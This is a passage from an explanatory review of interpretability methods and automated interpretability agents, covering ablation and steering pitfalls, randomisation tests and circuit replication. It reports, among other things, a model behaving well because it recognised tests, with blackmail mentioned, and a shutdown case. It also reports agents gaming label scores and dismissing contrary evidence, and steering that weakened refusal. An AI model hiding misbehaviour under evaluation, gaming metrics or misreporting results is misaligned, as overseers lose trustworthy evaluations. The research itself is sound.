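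Sufficiency is also a narrower claim than it seems. In a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's saved value restores the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output. The head is still as necessary as the neuron.

Joshi and colleagues see testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing necessity. Calling the component *the* mechanism requires separate evidence that no other pathway does the same job.

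### A worked example

An invented example combines these tests. A model refuses 100 prompts and answers another 100. A feature is active on 90 of the refused prompts and 10 of the answered ones, so its correlation with refusal is (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / (100 × 100) = 0.8. An agent sets the feature to zero on the refused prompts, and refusals fall from 100 to 98. Zeroing a random feature instead reduces them to 97. The agent then adds the feature's direction on the answered prompts, and the model refuses 60 of them, compared with 5 for a random direction of equal size.

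The ablation effect is 2 percentage points, one less than the effect of the random feature. With 100 prompts, a 95% confidence interval for the share of refusals lost runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so a large effect is unlikely and a small one is possible. The steering effect is 60 points, or 55 more than the random direction, with an interval of roughly 45 to 65. These results justify a report like this:

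> On these 200 prompts, the feature's activity tracks refusal closely (correlation 0.8). Zeroing it removed 2 of 100 refusals and zeroing one random feature removed 3, so we found no evidence that the model needs this feature to refuse. Adding its direction at the strength we used made the model refuse 60 of the 100 prompts it had answered, compared with 5 for one random direction of the same size, so the direction can induce refusal. We did not test other prompts, other strengths or more random controls. We also did not check whether other components compensated for the ablation, or whether the steered activations resemble any that the model produces without steering.

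The claim "this feature causes refusal" would mislead a developer who planned to reduce refusals by removing the feature. It would also be wrong, or at least premature, to say that the feature plays no part in refusal, because the ablation may have lowered the model's tendency to refuse on every prompt while changing the outcome on no more than two. A count of refusals can't detect that effect. An easy next step is to repeat the ablation with a continuous measure, such as the difference in score between the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer.

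### How an intervention can mislead

The 60 refusals might come from activations that the model never produces on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Patching with values from real runs can also produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, and a patch combines the horizontal position of a point on the right edge with the vertical position of a point at the top. The result lies r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods all moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution. This is often harmless, because later layers ignore the direction of the shift. As a control, an agent can compare the altered activations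 with natural ones and keep its steering within the feature's normal range.

A more serious problem arises when the unnatural activation switches on a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 how this can happen when researchers search for a direction to patch. The search can find a direction with two components, one that varies between prompts but has no effect on later layers, and another that would affect the output but never varies. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first component to change the second. The model then gives the expected answer through the dormant pathway, and the researcher concludes that the direction is part of the natural mechanism. Other researchers have disputed how often this occurs in practice.

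In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. The activations from these interventions tended to look more natural than those from genuine successes, so the control for unnatural activations does not work here.

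They instead hold the later neurons within the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

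How much this matters depends on the type of intervention. When Liu and Chen searched for the best direction to patch in a model with planted pathways of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came through those pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed signs of relying on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task showed such signs when they barred the search from the most obvious directions. The check would miss nearly all pathways of the subtler kind, so the low figures are only partly reassuring. Still, an agent that optimises a direction until the answer changes needs this control more than an agent that copies a whole activation from another prompt.

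Ablations can also mislead by making a component look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over when an ablation disables the usual ones. In one study, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only about 30% of the original contribution. An effect that size is usually still visible on a continuous metric but could easily disappear in a count of refusals. To control for this, researchers can ablate the suspected backups together with the component and run the denoising test, which can find components that are each sufficient alone. Google DeepMind lists this self-repair among the reasons a full account of a large network still seems far off.

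Several circuits can score perfectly on the same intervention test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A standard test of a proposed circuit sets everything outside it to zero and checks that the output stays the same. The circuits with only A, only B, and both all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0 when the real network outputs 1. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. An agent can use such interventions on single components as a control, though in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the candidates. Where the agent cannot separate them, it should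 report all of them.

Prompt edits can also be confounded, because changing one phrase usually changes several things. The sentence Google DeepMind added for Gemini clarified the order of priorities but also put more emphasis on shutdown. If the model then complied, the clearer priorities might have resolved its confusion, or the added emphasis might have overcome its reluctance. A control edit would stress shutdown just as strongly without stating which instruction comes first. Patching has the same problem, because its results depend on how the two prompts differ. Swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about national leaders will find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect a political leader or represent that the answer is a country. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest trying a range of corrupted prompts, and *From Approximation to Emergence*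 adds new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated activations.

Finally, agents can run many tests. If an agent tests 1,000 features that have no effect and accepts any result significant at the 5% level, it will get about 50 false positives. Testing each feature on only a few prompts adds to the problem, because the largest effects in a small sample are often partly luck. The agent can reduce these errors by choosing candidates on one set of prompts and testing them on another, and by making the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests. It also has to report how many features it tried, because a reader who sees only the strongest result cannot correct for the number of tests.

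### Dead salmons

Méloux and colleagues took their title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods make the same kind of mistake when they produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as automatic labelling can.

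The paper's own experiments trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using each layer of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and it survived a pass through random layers. However, in a test of whether the small model Pythia-160M encodes where places are, probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on randomised ones.

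For causal methods, the paper relies on other work. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations that all pass the causal tests, even when the network is random. Sutter and colleagues also proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks if the translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables is allowed to be sufficiently flexible. This evidence is a serious warning for an agent that searches through many circuits or flexible mappings until one fits, but less of a threat to a single ablation. Méloux and colleagues say that the effect of a fully specified intervention has a unique answer, and that the problem arises with the further claim that the mechanism is located in the component.

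The remedy they propose is a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised versions of the network, scores each resulting explanation, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that the method rarely does so well when there is nothing to find. With B randomised versions, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. The same limit applies to random directions. In the 200-prompt example, the agent compared its steering result with only one random direction, so p could not be lower than 1/2, however large the gap between 60 and 5. With twenty random directions, p could be as low as 0.048. If the agent had tested 1,000 features and divided the 5% threshold by 1,000, it would need 19,999 random draws. If it first narrowed the list to ten features on separate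 prompts, it would need 199.

The randomised version has to suit the question. A chatbot with completely random weights writes gibberish and never refuses anything, so beating it is weak evidence of a refusal feature. Méloux and colleagues list milder alternatives, including shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at one layer at random, reinitialising a single block and using a partly trained copy. Several of these need no more than one run of the model. But passing the test rules out only the alternative the researcher chose. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit with only A could beat any number of random networks and still be incomplete. Méloux and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to report their uncertainty and say whether only one explanation fits the evidence.

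### How much rigour is enough

The Google DeepMind team guards against self-deception differently, by judging a method on its results on a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a goal with future ones. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it evaluated by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, and says it would have progressed faster with proxy tasks. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false.

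The essay's main success story is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention was useful even though their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete. The essay also argues that methods that look inside a model are not inherently more rigorous. In the shutdown case, reading Gemini's reasoning and editing one prompt had been enough.

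Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task may not transfer. Such success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also work on the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and steering vectors that don't have the intended effect on unfamiliar text. Méloux and colleagues share much of the pragmatic outlook, but note that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if it has no random baseline and no estimate of uncertainty.

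The two sides share some ground. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, and it tells researchers to keep asking what would happen on different data. The demand for identification can be hard to meet, because the mathematical guarantees that Joshi and colleagues favour require data in which the relevant concepts vary separately, and researchers have to check whether that holds for the model in question. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework.

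They differ over what a successful intervention justifies claiming. Subtracting the vector raised Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment from 0% to 8%. The experiment supports that claim directly, and a comparison with random vectors would show whether the choice of vector mattered. It is a stronger claim that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that such a change comes from suppressing awareness and not from side effects of the steering. It also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it resort to blackmail. Stopping the remarks is therefore not enough to change the behaviour, and the vector that did change it may have altered something else as well. To predict how the model will treat real users, an auditor needs the stronger claim and would have to test the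 vector on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

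## Agents that choose their own experiments

An interpretability agent decides which experiments to run. It usually starts from the inputs on which a neuron or feature is most active, and writes down one or more hypotheses. It then designs an experiment whose result should depend on which hypothesis is right, runs it, and keeps, revises or drops each hypothesis. It repeats this loop until it is confident or reaches a limit, then writes its final label or report. Unlike a one-shot labeller, an agent can discover that its first idea was wrong, but only if it picks experiments that could expose the mistake.

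The claims an agent can make depend on what it changed and what it measured. Let x be the input, h a feature's activation and y the model's behaviour. An agent that edits the input and reads the activation measures p(h | do(x)), and can say what makes the feature active. If it edits the input and observes the behaviour, it measures p(y | do(x)), and can say which parts of the input the behaviour depends on. To find out what the feature does, it has to change the activation and measure p(y | do(h)).

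Researchers use the word "causal" for experiments on inputs as well as on internals. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) describes an agent that keeps several explanations of an SAE feature and writes test sentences for each. One feature in Qwen3-4B had a public label about negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". The paper's main score measures how reliably new text written from a label activates the feature. For ten features in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the score was 0.12 with the public labels and 0.67 with the agent's. Han and colleagues call this "causal validity", which is fair if the claim is that such text activates the feature. But they changed only the text, so the score, like the prediction scores for labels, doesn't measure the feature's effect on the model's output.

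### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, one of the first agents of this kind, which was built to study image models. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, and wrote short Python programs that called a set of tools. One tool returned the 15 images from a standard dataset that activated a neuron most strongly. Others generated new images from a description or edited existing ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. MAIA could also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which was not given the hypothesis, describe what a set of images had in common.

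*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* reports tests of MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image models. MAIA's descriptions were better than those of MILAN, a one-shot labeller, at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, and were often as good as those of human experts using the same tools. On 85 artificial neurons built with known labels, human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. These results concern p(h | do(x)), because MAIA changed images and never the neurons.

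One application of MAIA came closer to testing what neurons do. The researchers trained a classifier of four dog breeds on photos that nearly always paired each breed with one type of background, then tested it on photos that paired them differently. MAIA experimented on 50 neurons in the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to track a breed whatever the background. When the researchers retrained the final step of the classifier on only those 22, test accuracy rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. Accuracy was 75.7% with 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method and 70.5% with 22 chosen at random. Experiments on inputs can therefore be a good guide to which neurons to keep, although the researchers, not MAIA, changed the network and measured the result.

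Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where they built MAIA, says that it sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis and that it also drew premature conclusions from minimal evidence. The two problems make each other worse. Suppose a neuron's activation falls after half of all edits, regardless of what the edit changes. An agent that tries three edits will see three falls one time in eight, so if it tests eight wrong hypotheses this way, it should expect one to pass. If it also stops at the first hypothesis that passes, it will report that wrong hypothesis.

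Researchers still use agents modelled on MAIA. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version for small local models to label visual concepts. Its instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment and tell the agent to stop when it is confident. After 25 rounds, the agent receives a message asking it to conclude. Small experiments are a sensible way to explore, but they are a weak basis for a final claim without a larger test on new images.

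### An agent that rarely used its steering tool

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could intervene on a model's internals as well as its inputs. This was a project in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They started with the labels that Delphi, the open-source labelling library, produced for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B. They wanted labels that were short and readable, covered most of a feature's activations, stayed accurate on edge cases, had clear boundaries and mentioned any clear effect on the output.

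By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described input patterns when the feature seemed to be about the model's next word. Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of days and times for a feature that the researchers summed up in 14 words. Two were wrong. One of these was "short substrings", for a feature that responded to tokens ending in "u".

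The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, had tools aimed at each kind of failure. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, and it could test a hypothesis in four ways:

- write texts that should activate the feature;
- write texts that should not, such as sentences about music videos when the hypothesis was about recorded evidence;
- write matched pairs that differ only in the element under test;
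- write edge cases designed to break the hypothesis.

These are all interventions on the input. The agent could also intervene on the model's internals, using a steering tool that turned a feature up or down while the model wrote, and it could request a score for its current label at any point. It did better than Delphi on some features where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to words about television.

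The researchers then compared three sets of labels for 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote the human labels after testing prompts and using steering through Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The comparison used detection and fuzzing scores, which measure how well a label predicts activations, and a score based on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning.

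| Score | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Features on which it scored best | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The agent could run experiments that Delphi couldn't, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, but did no better on average. The people who had investigated most freely did worst. This may be because a correct statement about what a feature makes the model write next can be little help in predicting which texts activate it. For Feature 11, the human expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications, and this label scored 55% on detection, barely better than guessing. Delphi described the input patterns and scored 85.5%.

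The agent rarely used steering, even though the researchers had built the tool for features like this one. They attributed this to the scores, which steering results did not improve. On another feature, the agent ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then made 45 attempts in a row to reword its label, trying to gain 2% without investigating further. In several runs it found a correct explanation partway through and then revised it into a worse one. The scores influenced the agent even though nobody had trained it on them, because it could check them during a run and because the researchers kept revising its instructions. As they revised them, its labels came to resemble Delphi's.

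This explanation of why the agent neglected steering is plausible, but it is only an inference from observation. The agent may also have neglected steering because strong steering produced gibberish, because it tended to lose track of earlier findings in long runs, or because Haiku 4.5 is a small model that may plan experiments poorly whatever the score. The direct test would be to give the same agent a score that also counts steering results and see whether it steers more. Such scores already exist, including the intervention score from Paulo and colleagues, who developed Delphi.

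### Do poor features cap the score?

Parkhamchuk and Payne also consider another explanation for the results, that the features may be too messy for any short label to score much higher. One feature may respond to several unrelated things, or the autoencoder may have split a single concept across several features. The strongest activations often look tidy, but the researchers say that more than 98% of activations are weaker and much noisier. A label that covers the weaker activations needs qualifications, which make it harder for the grading model to apply.

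Parkhamchuk and Payne's evidence for a ceiling is that scores fall as a feature's activations spread over more words. When a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, the best of the three labels averaged 91.6%. When every token accounted for less than a tenth, it averaged 76.7%. Each group has only five features, and Parkhamchuk and Payne call this evidence weak. The agent's scores also correlated with Delphi's across features, at 0.81. The researchers take this as a sign that the two write similar labels, but it would also happen if some features were harder for any method to label.

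Two labels for the same feature score 55% and 85.5%, a gap that feature quality can't explain, although it can explain why some features score lower than others. The gap must come from the labels and from what the test counts as success. The experts' low average isn't evidence of a ceiling either, since Delphi scored 16 points higher. The automated methods hadn't reached a ceiling either, because a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both of them.

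So the scores probably reflect both the difficulty of describing some features and a test that measures the wrong thing for features that mainly affect output. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features mainly affect output. Scoring the same labels by their effects on output would show how much the choice of test matters, and repeating the comparison on cleaner features with the same test would show how much the choice of features matters. It would also help to have someone outside the project judge the human labels, since they were judged better by the project's own criteria.

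### Competing hypotheses and matched prompts

Confirmation bias is less of a danger when an agent has to compare several explanations, as InterpAgent does in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (ICML 2026). One part of the system searches for features that are more active on one group of prompts than another, such as Spanish versus other languages, and corrects for the number of features tested. This search produces associational evidence. A second part explains a chosen feature by intervening on the input. For each competing hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, then revises the hypotheses based on the failures. If two different explanations do about equally well, InterpAgent reports both, as it did for a feature that might have been about code and equations or about technical and scientific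 writing.

InterpAgent can also steer, but steering is optional and by default does not count towards the ranking of hypotheses. The ranking averages seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, a judge's rating and the size of the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. None of them measures a change in what the model writes, so an explanation can rank first without any evidence about the feature's effects, as in the Parkhamchuk and Payne study.

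A refined explanation scored higher than the one-shot label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit of refinement, because the one-shot label was compared with as many as four refinements. If all five explanations were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refinement would score highest for 80% of features by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and the GPT-4o mini result is well below it. However, the refinements often resemble each other, which would lower the share expected by chance, so the results may still reflect some real improvement. Comparing the one-shot label with only the final refinement, on new prompts, would show whether refinement helps.

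One worked example also shows how noisy the prompt tests can be. The one-shot label for a feature was about technology and troubleshooting, and every refinement added that the text was in informal French. Two of these refinements had nearly identical wording, but the expected activating texts scored 1.39 standard deviations above the controls on the prompts written for one and 0.72 below on the prompts written for the other. With so few prompts, the ranking partly depends on which sentences the agent happened to write.

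*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* includes some interventions on model internals. In one, a user asked for a feature related to explosives. InterpAgent found a candidate and steered the model strongly away from it, which weakened the model's refusal of a hazardous request. The model still answered a harmless prompt normally and still refused an unrelated illicit request. The paper's discussion describes the result as "consistent with the discovered direction contributing to the refusal circuit", which is about as much as one target prompt can support. The two other prompts suggest that the effect is specific to the topic. Steering with a random direction of the same size would test whether it is specific to the feature, and testing more prompts would give a refusal rate.

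### A vision agent that checks its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) adds a second stage to MAIA's loop. Its agent, SAIA, looks for visual details that an image classifier relies on, such as flowers when it is supposed to recognise a vase. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model describes ten images that the classifier should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that it should score low. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA looks at what went wrong and starts another round. It usually finishes in two to four rounds, with a limit of ten.

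In one run, SAIA concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. The check showed that the classifier scored images highest when a child was playing with the bear. Pictures of classrooms tend to include children, so the first experiments had changed both the setting and the presence of children. Generated images are prone to this problem because a new image differs from the old one in many ways. When the editing tool works, editing a single image gives better control.

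In every experiment, SAIA intervenes on the input and reads the classifier's output, so it measures p(y | do(x)). This can support the claim that a model relies on a visual detail, but not a claim about which part of the network is responsible. SAIA found that CLIP, a widely used image model, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

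Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers they had built with planted dependencies, so they knew the right answers. One was a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores better with each round, and better than a MAIA-style agent's conclusions did. They also predicted the scores better than the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more attempts. The advantage was more modest when a judge compared conclusions with the planted dependency. For strong dependencies, the judge chose SAIA's conclusions over the alternatives in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

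SAIA did worse on dependencies that go against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man is wearing the apron. Li and colleagues think the assumptions of the underlying language model narrow the hypotheses SAIA considers, which is another form of confirmation bias. SAIA also had trouble when either of two details was enough to trigger a classifier. It identified both details in only one of five such classifiers, compared with four of five that required both, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach. The MAIA-style agent never found both. SAIA probably stopped once it had found one detail that worked. Backup components inside a network can cause the same mistake. An agent can guard against it by checking whether scores stay high when the detail it found is missing.

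### When the test includes steering

Newer models are much better at designing experiments on inputs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten recent agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked each to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write test texts and read the activations. While looking for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 tested a promising candidate on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". Both activated it strongly, so the agent concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

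The researchers then scored each chosen feature on selectivity and steering. Selectivity measures how well the feature's activations separate texts about the concept from similar texts and unrelated ones. For steering, a judge rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in the steered model's answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers subtracted the rating for the unsteered model or for steering with a random direction of the same size, whichever was higher, and scaled the difference to a maximum of 100. The best agent scored 92.91 on selectivity, against 98.92 for features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75, which are gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 rating points.

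Some of the poor results came from agents running the right control and then drawing the wrong conclusion from it. On the Portuguese task, Opus 5 compared the same sentence in three languages and submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that was highly active on a medical history without symptoms, and dismissed this result as negligible in its report.

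Even when the agents read activations correctly, the activations did not reliably predict how well a feature would steer the model. GPT-5.6 Sol found a weakly active feature that separated Portuguese from everything else. It ranked far below the experts' choice by activation strength but steered the model towards Portuguese slightly better, scoring 88.8 against 85.0.

The agents had no way to steer before submitting an answer, so the gap in steering scores doesn't show that they are bad at causal experiments. The comparison also favours the experts, since some of their features came from a public list of features already known to work for steering. The result shows what happens when an agent chooses a feature on activation evidence and someone else relies on it to change behaviour. Giving the agents a steering tool, and telling them that their features will be scored on steering, would show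 how much of the gap remains.

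## Checking an agent's conclusions against published work, code and data

An agent that explains a whole circuit writes a paragraph or more about every component, and a score for activations or steering covers only a small part of this. Researchers have tried to check more of it by comparing the agent's account with one published by human experts, or by opening the agent's files and rerunning its work.

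### Six published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published circuit analyses. In each, human researchers had found the components behind a behaviour and described what they do. The best known analysis covers indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". The published circuit has 18 attention heads (components that move information between words) in six groups. One group, the "name mover" heads, copies the right name to the end of the sentence, and another, the "S-inhibition" heads, keeps the name movers from copying the repeated name. The other analyses cover the same task in a different model, comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box.

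The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received the list of components and 20 prompts for each task, so it did not have to find the circuits itself. It studied one component at a time with three main tools. The logit lens turns a component's output into word scores, skipping the later layers. Attention patterns show which earlier words a head draws on. Activation patching is the only one of the three that changes the model's computation. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds of experiments and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

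The agent's instructions required it to use patching, not just observation, and to separate correlations from causally verified mechanisms in its final account.

Haklay and colleagues used three scores to compare an agent's account of a circuit with the published one. For the first, GPT-5 read the agent's description of each component and picked the closest match among the published descriptions for that circuit. The score is the share of components it matched to the right group. The second score is computed the same way from the agent's description of each group. The third measures how much the agent's grouping of components overlaps with the published grouping, without using the descriptions.

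They also scored a one-shot system, which received the tools' output for ten prompts, with the prompts for patching chosen at random. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Both came fairly close to the published accounts, but neither matched them consistently. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a similar result with feature labels, where letting an agent experiment freely did not raise its average score.

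### Why agreement with a paper is weak evidence

Picking the closest of a few descriptions is an easy test. The circuit for comparing years has only two published groups, so a random guess would be right half the time. One group contains only attention heads and the other only MLP layers, the model's other main type of component. An agent could get the grouping right by sorting the components by type, without running an experiment.

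The scoring also doesn't penalise overclaiming. The agent's final report on head 9.9, one of the name movers, cites attention patterns, the logit lens and patching, and gives 0.08 to 0.16 as the drop in the probability of the right name when the head is disrupted. It adds that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions follow predictable patterns. None of the agent's tools could test that claim, but the judge only has to decide which published description is closest to the report.

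The published accounts can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that copies information from the word just before. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The original label came from work on IOI prompts, so the 42% is better evidence of how widely the label applies than of the head's role in that task. An agent would still score lower for doubting the label.

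The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. The published analysis describes 40 heads as fetching the right object. In a sample of 500, the heads attended most to that object on 2% to 90% of prompts, depending on the head. Haklay and colleagues also patched each head, which raised the probability of the right object by at least 1% on 3% to 18% of prompts. Low percentages in this patching test fit the published label, but a head with no effect would also get a low percentage, so the test can catch a head that works against the right answer but not one that does nothing.

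An agent's conclusions can also match a published result because the agent remembers it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything. Claude listed the published heads by layer and number, and its list matched the paper exactly for four of the six groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms. Its reproduction of the circuit was also imperfect, even though it effectively knew the answer. On box tracking, Claude said it did not know the published circuit, but it guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example prompt.

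An agent that remembers a circuit can report a true causal claim that its own experiments do not support, and this counts as a success under a replication score. On a new circuit it cannot remember, the same agent may make causal claims with the same confidence. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the experiments. On the IOI task, the agent tested other verbs, sentences in which both people act, and companies in place of people. The one-shot system could not run any of these tests but scored about the same.

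### Corrupting the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the output of every tool on the IOI task:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the true results when α is 0 and only shuffled numbers when α is 1. Both systems' accuracy fell substantially once α went above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their scores. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still read the results despite the noise.

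An example shows why the second explanation is plausible. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. With α at 0.5, the tool reports about 0.45 for "Mary" and 0.45 for an irrelevant word, and anyone who looks at a few prompts will see that the right name keeps appearing. With α at 0.8, "Mary" gets 0.18 and the irrelevant word gets 0.72, so the pattern is much harder to find.

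A more important limit for causal claims is that the noise affected all the tools at once. The drop in accuracy shows that the systems used some of the tools' results, but not that they used the patching results. Corrupting only the patching results, and leaving the attention patterns and logit lens alone, would be more informative. If the agent still wrote that patching had confirmed its hypothesis, the causal part of its report would have come from something other than the patching results.

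Reversing the evidence is a sharper test than adding noise, because an agent that follows the evidence should then reach the opposite conclusion. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on agents that answer scientific questions from data. Harmless edits, such as renaming genes, left the answers the same 98% of the time, as often as running the agent twice on unedited data. When the researchers removed the evidence behind the right answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was gone but often gave the original answer anyway, and they often kept it even when the evidence was reversed. A similar test for circuit analysis would flip the sign of the patching results for a name mover head and check whether the agent reports that the head suppresses the right name.

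### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. One part of an attention head (its KQ circuit) determines which words it attends to, and another (its OV circuit) determines what information it passes on. The researchers exchanged these parts separately between every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task, and defined the distance between two heads as

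distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-word predictions before and after the swap. They then computed a silhouette score for each grouping, which for a single head is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

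| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

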